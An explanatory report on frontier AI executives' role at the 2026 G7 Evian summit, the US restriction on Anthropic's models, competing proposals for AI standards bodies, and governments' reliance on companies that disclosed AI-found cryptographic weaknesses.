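# AI company executives in the G7 and other government security forums, and the balance between state authority and private capability

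## The G7, the leading AI companies and the two kinds of power at issue

Heads of government now discuss security directly with the chief executives of the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). On June 17, 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) for a working lunch on AI in the French resort of Évian-les-Bains. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for all customers because it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice. The order was still keeping the company's best products off the market at the time of the lunch. Much of what governments and AI companies did in 2026 raised the question of how a government can need a company's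 help and still shut down its product.

### The G7

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union takes part fully but is not counted as one of the seven. *What Does the G7 Do?*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the EU's position as "nonenumerated". Six members first met in 1975, at Rambouillet in France, to discuss inflation and the recession that followed an oil embargo. Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others suspended it over the annexation of Crimea. The seven economies produced about 45 percent of world output in 2025.

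The G7's founders had economics in mind, but its leaders were soon discussing the Cold War as well. France had planned the Evian summit around economic imbalances, but leaders spent most of their time there on the wars in Ukraine and Iran, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). A G7 summit is in practice a security forum, a meeting or body in which governments discuss threats to national or international security.

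The G7 has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2025). A different member takes over the presidency each January. That member hosts the summit, provides the money and staff, sets the priorities and decides which outside countries to invite. The leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts before the summit.

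The French president, Emmanuel Macron, made those choices in 2026. He picked mainly economic subjects, according to his finance minister's remarks published by the French Treasury. The French Foreign Ministry named Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries, and *Participants* (2026), from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, also lists Qatar, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Canada's list the year before was rather different and included Australia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

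The G7 has no charter, so no rule entitles a company to a seat or keeps one out. Executives attend because the host wants them there. Macron's office announced that the three AI chiefs would attend, according to The News International's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google leaders to meet at G7 summit* (2026), and Macron invited OpenAI's Sam Altman personally, according to Behram's *The Company They Keep* (2026). The United States takes over the presidency in 2027, so the government that ordered Anthropic's models off limits to foreigners will decide the next guest list.

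G7 statements are not legally binding. Unlike a treaty, which creates duties because states sign and ratify it, a G7 statement is a text that leaders agree to release, and no court can enforce it against a member, let alone a company. The German Health Ministry's *The Group of Seven* gives the usual defence, that the decisions still carry political weight because many other countries and international organisations look to what such large economies decide.

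The Evian text on frontier AI is soft even by that standard. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders "ask" their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks, and "ask" a cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate". They also "encourage" cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The statement places no obligations on AI companies. For the second year running, the summit ended without a joint communiqué covering all its business.

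G7 members mostly keep promises of this kind, though a promise to hold further discussions is easy to keep. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) puts their compliance with the AI and quantum-computing commitments of the 2018 and 2025 summits at 74 percent, and with the wider set of digital commitments from 2025 at 91 percent.

### Frontier models and where their makers are

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same system can write software, summarise a contract and look for security flaws in a computer network. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later.

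That makes rules hard to write, and the US government has settled on something narrower. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, directs several agencies to build a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies then decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". A model's skill at law or medicine does not affect the decision. Because the tests are secret, a developer cannot look up whether its model qualifies and has to ask. The order sets up a voluntary procedure for this, which the law firm Lathrop GPM describes in its summary.

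Three frontier AI companies matter most here. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google, a Californian company, bought it in 2014.

A company's home state is the state whose law governs its headquarters and main operations. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the United States. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Altman told the leaders in the closed session at Evian that his company would be "governed by the laws of the United States". Google DeepMind is harder to classify because British law applies to its London offices and staff, while American law applies to the parent company that sells its models. On most security questions, the United States has more power over it than Britain does.

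*AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) lists a smaller AI lab in each of the other G7 countries: Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France, Black Forest Labs in Germany, Domyn in Italy, Sakana AI in Japan and Synthesia in Britain. Each government can regulate its country's lab as it likes, but when it wants the strongest models, it has to deal with firms that answer mainly to the United States.

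### What a company can do and what a state can forbid

Private capability is what a company can build, discover or do that a government cannot do for itself. State authority is a government's legal power to order, forbid, exclude or punish.

Suppose a company trains a model that finds a class of software flaw, and no government agency has a tool that can match it. The company's home state cannot find those flaws by passing a law, but it can forbid the company to sell the model abroad or at all, and the company's technical ability does not exempt it from the law. A foreign government is in a weaker position than either, because it can neither find the flaws nor order the company to share the tool.

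When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, the company showed that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. In July 2026 Anthropic described how its researchers had used the model to attack cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. They seriously weakened HAWK, a digital-signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and found a better attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

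The results announced in December were more serious. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies judged that the public faced no immediate threat. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government therefore learned of the weaknesses from the companies, but its call for the whole country to move to newer cryptographic standards could carry more force than one from them.

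More than one company can have the same private capability. Two firms reached the December findings independently. In June, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had acted over something commonplace, because publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic is an interested party. Still, claims that only one company can do something tend not to stay true for long in this industry, and a government deciding how much it needs a particular supplier has to guess how long that company's lead will last.

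Private capability can also come from supplying something a government depends on, without a discovery. The US military relied heavily on Anthropic's software, and until early 2026 the company supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon still excluded the company after a dispute over the safeguards on its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the decision by saying that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). On this view, depending on a supplier that sets its own conditions is dangerous, and the danger grows with the supplier's capability.

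State authority is also limited, because an order needs a basis in law and can be challenged in court. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's customers brought such a challenge over the June 12 restrictions. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but it wanted that power exercised through a transparent process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. It said the June 12 action met neither condition.

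### Why a leader would talk to a chief executive

Governments had many channels for dealing with companies. France's G7 presidency alone had seven ministerial tracks (one of them for digital affairs), almost 60 working groups, and 13 "engagement groups" for outside interests. One of these, the Business 7, represents business. The United States and Britain also have public bodies that test frontier models: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic says UK AISI and the US government both tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

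Kirton says the direct meeting happened because no G7 leader is an expert on AI and because the release of Mythos shocked all of them by exposing how weak their cyber defences were. He offers no evidence of what each leader knew, and a lack of expertise alone would be a reason for leaders to consult their own officials, who have no commercial interest in the matter.

A better reason is that the chief executive knows some of the facts and makes many of the decisions. Government testers can examine the model that a company gives them, but the chief executive knows what the company is training now, when it plans to release the result and which customers will get it first, and he can change those plans. The Business 7 cannot, since it arrives, in Kirton's description, with a pre-negotiated list of recommendations on a broad range of subjects. An association can tell a president what the industry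 would like, but it cannot promise that Anthropic will keep a model available in Canada.

Leaders outside the United States have a further motive, since they cannot tell these companies whom to supply and have to ask. Axios reports that Altman held one-to-one meetings with many heads of state at Evian and heard repeatedly that their countries wanted AI companies as dependable partners. Behram interprets the whole guest list this way, as the work of a G7 "increasingly organized around power it does not formally hold", and groups the AI executives with another guest, the oil-producing United Arab Emirates.

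The comparison works up to a point, because the AI companies and the Emirates both control a supply that the members want. But the Emirates are a sovereign state, and had just left the oil producers' cartel to pump as much as they wanted. Anthropic received its instructions from Washington at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and complied. Axios goes further than Behram and calls the companies the equivalent of nation-states, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's compliance.

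The drawback of direct access is that the executive is both the best-informed person in the room and the one with the most money at stake. A leader with little technical knowledge is poorly placed to notice when the briefing becomes a sales pitch. Altman himself gave the leaders a similar warning: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

### Six dates from 2026

The June 12 restriction was a letter from the US Commerce Department to a single company, though Kirton calls it an executive order. The executive order of June 2 is a separate document, which is voluntary and requires no licence.

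The phrase "trusted partners", meaning organisations or countries approved for access to restricted models, is more confusing because it is used in three contexts. Under the June 2 order, trusted partners may receive a model shortly before its public release. The Commerce Department's letter of June 26 let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. At Evian, leaders discussed a scheme of the same name to give countries other than the United States access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

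- March 3: The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk (a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems), the first such move against an American company, Quartz (2026) reports.
- June 2: President Donald Trump issues the executive order on voluntary government testing of frontier models.
- June 12: The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic takes both offline.
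- June 17: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind meet the G7 leaders at Evian.
- June 30: The Commerce Department withdraws the June 12 controls, and Anthropic restores worldwide access to Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reports.
- December 5: Anthropic and OpenAI disclose that their unreleased models have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

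## How AI executives came to meet G7 leaders at Evian in June 2026

Technology executives had spoken to governments about security for years before Evian, mostly in smaller roles than the one Macron gave them. How much an executive can achieve in a security forum depends a good deal on the kind of invitation.

### The forms of access

Kirton counts Evian as only the second G7 summit at which leaders held a formal session with people from the private sector. The first was at Deauville in May 2011, also hosted by France, when Russia was still a member and the group was called the G8. The guests, who included Eric Schmidt of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, came from an internet forum that President Nicolas Sarkozy had held in Paris that week. The leaders' declaration included a section on the internet. Italy devoted a whole session to AI at its 2024 summit, as Behram notes, but the main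 guest was Pope Francis.

On July 18, 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI, which Britain had called while it held the council's presidency. Clark told the members that they could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone, much as Altman would tell the G7 three years later. His role was limited, since briefers speak for a few minutes and have no vote, and the council adopted nothing that day.

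A seat on an advisory board lasts longer than a single meeting. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed Altman and Amodei to its new Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, along with the heads of Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. The 22-member board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, including power grids and transport. Board members can comment on draft policies over months. But the department chooses and can dismiss them, and in January 2025 the incoming Trump administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees.

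A company that signs a pledge makes a promise of its own. Governments, not companies, signed the declaration at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, although people often cite that summit as an example of a company pledge. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, puts the number of signatories at 29. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies attended and agreed with a smaller group of governments that public bodies should test new models before release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed their own set of voluntary safety commitments.

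Some appearances fit none of these forms. In September 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, interviewed Altman at a meeting of G20 innovation ministers. Altman called the government's voluntary review of Astra, a model that OpenAI was about to release, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He was praising the review to the minister whose department includes CAISI, the US government's testing body.

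### The invitations to Evian

The French presidency drew up the guest list for the working lunch and released the names on June 12. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026) reported that the three frontier companies had confirmed their chiefs would attend. The story appeared early in the morning, many hours before the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic. The dispute was therefore not the reason Macron invited Amodei, although it made Amodei the most closely watched guest.

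Macron also had commercial reasons to welcome the executives. Quartz (2026) describes a long campaign to attract technology investment to France. Macron had sought out the founder of the Japanese investor SoftBank, which then committed €45 billion to AI infrastructure in the country, and Salesforce promised €2 billion for its French operations. Salesforce sells business software and does not build frontier models, so its chief executive, Marc Benioff, probably got a seat at the lunch more because of that investment than because of the dangers of AI.

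The French G7 Presidency's *Program for the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026) lists the official theme as "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence". The lunch began at 12:30 on the last day, and the summit closed at 14:30.

In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026), the French president says that all the leaders of the G7 and its partner countries took part in the meeting, with around a dozen technology executives. The G7 Information Centre (2026) lists seven national leaders, two EU presidents and five partner countries as participants, which brings the total to about 26 people. The meeting lasted two hours, so if everyone had spoken for equally long, each person would have had less than five minutes.

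Reuters' *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety* (2026) lists eleven executives, from a list that French officials called incomplete. Chan adds the head of Italy's Domyn, which brings the total to twelve, the number of invitations The National (2026) reports.

| Country | Company | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | Sam Altman |
| United States | Anthropic | Dario Amodei |
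| United States | Meta | Alexandr Wang (chief AI officer) |
| United States | Salesforce | Marc Benioff |
| United Kingdom (American parent) | Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis |
| United Kingdom | Synthesia | Victor Riparbelli |
| France | Mistral AI | Arthur Mensch |
| Germany | Black Forest Labs | Robin Rombach |
| Italy | Domyn | Uljan Sharka |
| Japan | Sakana AI | Ren Ito |
| Canada | Cohere | Aidan Gomez |
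| India (partner country) | Sarvam AI | Pratyush Kumar, according to Reuters; Vivek Raghavan, according to The National |

Every G7 member had at least one company at the meeting. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, thinks France did this on purpose, because the other members had come to see dependence on the United States as a liability. Macron has long campaigned for European technology, so that may be right. But a host would be unlikely to invite companies from only one of the seven countries, so ordinary summit courtesy could have produced much the same list.

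### Who sat with whom

Axios reports that Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis at lunch, and Macron sat between Benioff and Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Macron wanted Anthropic's models back on sale in Europe. Trump's government had taken them off the market, and Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left" and "woke" company in a social media post.

Trump brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Lutnick's department had sent the June 12 letter, and Anthropic had not yet settled the matter with his officials. The National predicted that the Europeans would avoid the subject and talk about cooperation, but Macron came close to raising it. Newsday (2026) reports that he said afterwards he had pleaded forcefully with the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself,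 and that he called the American order a "strictly nationalist" reaction.

Several executives also met Macron alone. Amodei, Altman and Wang each posed with him in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister would normally sit. Macron discussed with Amodei ways of getting access to the restricted models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Neither man could lift the American export control, which limited what the conversation could achieve.

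The seating impressed several commentators. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank that takes donations from Google and Meta, describes "sovereigns of intelligence" sitting beside the "sovereigns of geography". Seating is good evidence of how the host wanted to treat the executives, but not of their power. The leaders adopted every text at Evian, and the executives had no vote on them.

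### What Altman, Hassabis and Amodei asked for

No reporters attended the lunch. OpenAI released excerpts from Altman's speech, Axios confirmed a few remarks by each of the three men, and anonymous sources spoke to the American broadcaster CNBC. Almost everything published about the executives' requests comes from one of these three accounts.

Altman asked for a permanent international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse what the models can do and how dangerous they are, and give governments a place to cooperate. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) reports that he told the leaders to expect systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two, and said that technologists know a lot about AI but have no special wisdom about humanity. He also wanted wide access to the technology once safeguards were in place.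 The public has only the passages of the speech that OpenAI chose to release.

Hassabis wanted an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. He set out the details the following month in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which takes as its model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The AI body would get most of its money from the industry, and its board would include independent experts and open-source developers. It would design the tests, and models that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". It would also work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test models for dangers to national security. Testing would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model, according to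 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Amodei's requests are the hardest to establish. Axios confirmed only one remark, in which he told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Axios interprets this as an appeal to democracies to stand together against authoritarian governments, while Brookings interprets it as a complaint about countries writing different rules, which would make it more expensive to sell the same product everywhere. He may well have meant both.

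The rest comes from CNBC's unnamed sources, who said Amodei asked for joint limits on chip exports to China and a shared system for controlling access to the strongest models, and that he wanted countries to work together against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Quartz (2026) and PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) repeat their account. The requests fit Anthropic's commercial position. Chip limits would slow its Chinese competitors, and a shared access system might let it sell to approved customers in allied countries, which the June 12 order had just stopped it from doing.

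Gomez of Cohere, one of the smaller companies, told the Associated Press that he had instead urged the democracies to build "the second most capable AI" as well as the first. China now holds second place, so a Canadian or European lab would have to overtake it. Before the summit, Gomez had said that Cohere aimed to bring every G7 country into partnerships that guarantee ownership of models, data and computing power. Sharka of Domyn, another smaller company, had some sympathy for Trump, telling Politico that Anthropic had forced the government to act by advertising its models as so good at finding software flaws.

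### Did all three call for a US-led coalition?

The PYMNTS article does not support the claim in its headline and first sentence that all three men called for a US-led coalition. It attributes the coalition plan to a source who described Amodei's remarks, adds that Hassabis also spoke, and then quotes a passage from Altman that does not mention the United States. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, credits the idea only to Amodei and Hassabis and treats Altman's forum as a separate proposal. Quartz does the same.

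Constantin's claim relies on two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC, and PYMNTS also relies on CNBC. Quartz cites unnamed people whose account closely matches CNBC's. The reports of the coalition in three publications should therefore probably count as one report.

Axios confirmed that Hassabis asked for an American-led body. Amodei's one confirmed remark does not mention American leadership, and neither do the published parts of Altman's speech. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters straight after the lunch that governments and companies had discussed a forum of democracies for safety standards, and that the United States would lead it. By mid-July Altman had proposed a US-led forum himself, in the *Financial Times*. It would certify countries and companies, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. PYMNTS was therefore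 wrong about what Altman is known to have said at lunch, but its headline fairly describes what OpenAI wanted.

"Coalition" also refers loosely to three different plans. Amodei's version, if the unnamed sources are right, would control who gets the technology and would exclude China. Hassabis wanted a technical body that tests models. Altman described a forum for governments, and the July version added the power to withhold access. A country could join Hassabis's or Altman's and still object to Amodei's, particularly if it sells a lot to China.

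The other leaders' reaction is also unclear. According to Constantin's full headline, Canada said yes to the coalition. CNBC's sources said Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could play a lead role in setting standards, but Carney would not comment publicly. On the way to the summit, he had said publicly that the Anthropic episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". He could hold both views, since a country can accept American standards and still want a second supplier.

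American interest in such a body was new. In February 2025 the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, reportedly because it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, according to CSIS. Sixteen months later Trump and senior officials were discussing an international standards effort, but one the United States would lead. China had signed the Paris declaration, and on the day of the lunch its foreign minister, Wang Yi, made a competing offer of a global AI organisation open to every country.

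### What the leaders adopted

The leaders adopted nine statements at Evian, all unanimously, according to Macron. They cover subjects from Ebola to drug trafficking, and none is devoted to AI. The statement on economic growth includes one paragraph on frontier models.

The G7 leaders also asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss productivity and jobs, with help from financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies. The cyber expert group, which is to share information and "identify best practices", advises the same ministers and governors, so most of the work on frontier models went to officials whose first concern is the safety of banks.

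The paragraph omits the executives' proposals for a standards body, a testing regime and an arrangement for access to American models, and it does not name the United States or China. The timetable probably explains some of this. Envoys normally negotiate such texts well before a summit, and the leaders held their session on growth at nine in the morning, so the wording was very likely final by the time Altman, Hassabis and Amodei spoke.

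Elsewhere in the statement, in a passage about oil, gas and fertiliser, the leaders call on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". The United States had suddenly restricted exports of two AI models five days earlier, but it agreed to this line, and it is hard to believe that anyone meant it as a rebuke over Claude.

Bitter reports that the leaders went further, unanimously agreeing on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems, which would be much closer to what Altman wanted. The growth statement contains no such agreement. The mention of algorithmic systems suggests that the quotation comes from the leaders' call on protecting children online, which also deals with recommendation systems. In that context, the agreement would apply to what platforms show to minors and would not be a decision on testing frontier models for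 cyberattacks.

Before the summit, OpenAI's Lehane said that technology firms would leave with a package of voluntary commitments and that the safety of young people was at the top of Altman's agenda. But Macron's list of what the summit adopted includes no company pledge. The call on protecting children says that digital services have "an important role and opportunity" to make their platforms safe by design, but the companies did not sign it.

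### What Macron and the diplomats said

Macron claimed much more than the adopted text contains. He told reporters that the leaders had agreed to build a platform for several democracies to set common standards and share what they learn about security risks. Ministers would meet in September to finish the work. He also expected progress within weeks on wider access to the leading American models (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

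Macron attended the meeting and spoke on the record, so his account deserves some weight. But he was one participant describing an unwritten agreement, and as host he wanted a success from the last G7 summit of his presidency. Lehane said that the United States would lead the forum, an important difference from Macron, who spoke of cooperation between democracies without saying who would lead. Trump told the press that the meeting had been "excellent" and that AI was "great and could be bad". Gomez thought that the consensus was "we need something".

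The evidence for the "trusted partners" scheme for allied access to American models is weaker still. Reports of it from Evian come largely from anonymous diplomats, who called the talks "delicate and evolving" and had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. Quartz reported that people who described the lunch anonymously called it an exchange of views that produced nothing concrete.

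A vague beginning need not stay vague. Brookings points out that the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, in 1989. Its standards are not a treaty, but a country that ignores them can end up on a blacklist, and banks then avoid doing business there. Brookings wants the same for AI: governments should accept the executives' offer of a standards body, give civil society a place in it and make the results enforceable. (Its second example is shakier. It credits G7 leaders with creating the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, but central bankers founded that committee in 1974.)

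Governments could penalise money laundering by cutting off access to the big financial centres, which every country needs. The comparable penalty for AI would be losing access to frontier models. Of the governments at the lunch, only the United States could impose that penalty on the others at the time.

### What compliance scores can show

Kirton is more hopeful about the G7's record, calling the group a "proven performer" on AI and quantum computing based on the G7 Research Group's compliance scores. The United States scores 76 percent on the AI and quantum commitments, compared with a member average of 74 percent. On the wider digital commitments from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, it scores 84 percent, compared with an average of 91 percent.

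These percentages are easy to misunderstand. The group's analysts give each member a mark for each commitment they assess: +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. They average the marks and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100:

percentage = (average mark + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

A government that partly kept every promise would have an average mark of 0 and a score of 50 percent. A score of 74 percent corresponds to an average mark of 0.48. Members could reach that by fully keeping 74 percent of their promises and ignoring the rest. They could also reach it by fully keeping 48 percent and partly keeping the others, though they would then have finished far less of what they promised.

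The scores show that governments usually take some action after G7 statements. Under the Trump administration, the United States did not score below the average on AI and quantum computing. It scored seven points below the average on the Kananaskis commitments, but that score was still high.

Compliance scores cannot show that a promise caused a government's action, because the government may have planned to do the same thing anyway. They also don't measure ambition, because an easy promise counts for as much as a hard one. Bitter reports that digital matters accounted for 47 percent of all commitments at Kananaskis and a smaller share at Evian, and argues that better substance made up for the drop, but a compliance score could not settle that argument.

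The scores also cover only what the leaders promised. No commitment at Kananaskis or Evian obliges the United States to keep American models available to its allies, so the June 12 order does not count against its record. Only governments make the commitments, so the G7 Research Group does not score companies. Its scores would not change if Anthropic or OpenAI broke an assurance it gave a prime minister over lunch.

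## What the companies learn first and how governments check it

During training, a company begins to learn what its new model can do, before anyone outside does, and it decides whom to tell.

Skills such as finding software flaws emerge as a model trains on a very large amount of text and code and on practice tasks. Developers do not program these skills in, so they have to run tests to see which ones have appeared. Their staff can test unfinished versions during training, while outsiders have to wait until the company releases the model or gives them access. Developers also usually have better tools and more computing time than a government laboratory, which can change the result. A model that fails at a task in an hour may succeed with better tools and a week of computing time.

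### Mythos Preview and its first users

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it would not offer the model to the general public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model could also work out how to exploit such flaws, which greatly shortens the time a hacker needs to prepare an attack.

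Anthropic (2026) gave the model instead to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before other developers' models caught up. The announcement names eleven outside organisations, all American: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; one bank, JPMorganChase; and Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access.

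The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). It probably was, but it also meant that a private company was deciding which banks would be among the first to use the new tool to look for security flaws in their own systems. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials, but it did not say that those officials had chosen the members.

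Governments reacted quickly. Bloomberg reported that same week that Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the risk. UK AISI had access to the model and published its own measurements within a week. In June, intelligence agencies from several allied countries issued a joint warning about AI-powered cyberattacks, without naming any company. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes the warning: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

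Anthropic has since opened Project Glasswing to applications. Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, which cover newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Weaknesses that nobody will name

Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and on a cut-down version of AES in July, and *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes them in enough detail for specialists to examine. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains how they could check the results. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic can share the code for anyone to test whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only speeds up an existing kind of attack. A proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, can help, but a human expert still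 has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

Outsiders have neither code nor a theorem for the findings announced in December. Anthropic and OpenAI said only that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had for months been telling CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's classified networks. VandeHei writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

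The public heard about it on December 2, when the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they had reached that assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". The government's public assessment therefore relied partly on the firms that had made the discoveries.

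*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its release, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA referred to a "significant threat". Post-quantum cryptography relies on mathematical problems that even a future quantum computer should be unable to solve, and the two companies say the new weaknesses do not affect the US standards for it.

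A threat can be significant without being immediate, and cryptographers use the word "broken" even for methods that nobody can yet exploit. P-256, for example, is a widely used method based on elliptic curves, a type of equation. The best publicly known attack with an ordinary computer needs about 2^128 steps. If someone found an attack that needed only 2^100, it would be more than 200 million times faster, and a cryptographer would call P-256 broken. But a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years to recover one key. An intelligence agency would worry that the next improvement might come soon. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, so a secret that has to last 20 years is at risk from an attack that becomes practical in ten.

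No official has said whether P-256 is the problem. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other main method in use, were affected. The NSA's list of methods to remove led the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda to infer that someone had found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

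Soghoian's main complaint is that the experts who know the details can't explain them because, as he understands it, they have had to promise secrecy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, published one short statement that named no algorithms. Businesses therefore had to plan expensive upgrades from hints on social media. The American cybersecurity agencies and the companies had wanted to warn people without helping attackers, but for several days they mostly confused people, and Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

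The second attempt was better organised. On December 5 the White House reposted the companies' joint statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that an unnamed US official said people did not need to hoard food.

### The British confirmation and the reported pause

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the code-breaking agency GCHQ, provided the best outside evidence that the discovery was real. On December 3 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse added that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use and was unrelated to a theoretical attack on post-quantum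 cryptography that Anthropic had published three days earlier.

Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He said exploiting the weakness would remain "the domain of national security", out of reach of ordinary criminals. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for moving the most important systems to post-quantum methods.

The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA. Britain has one of the three frontier companies in its capital and one of the world's oldest code-breaking services, but on this matter it still depended on what the US government chose to share.

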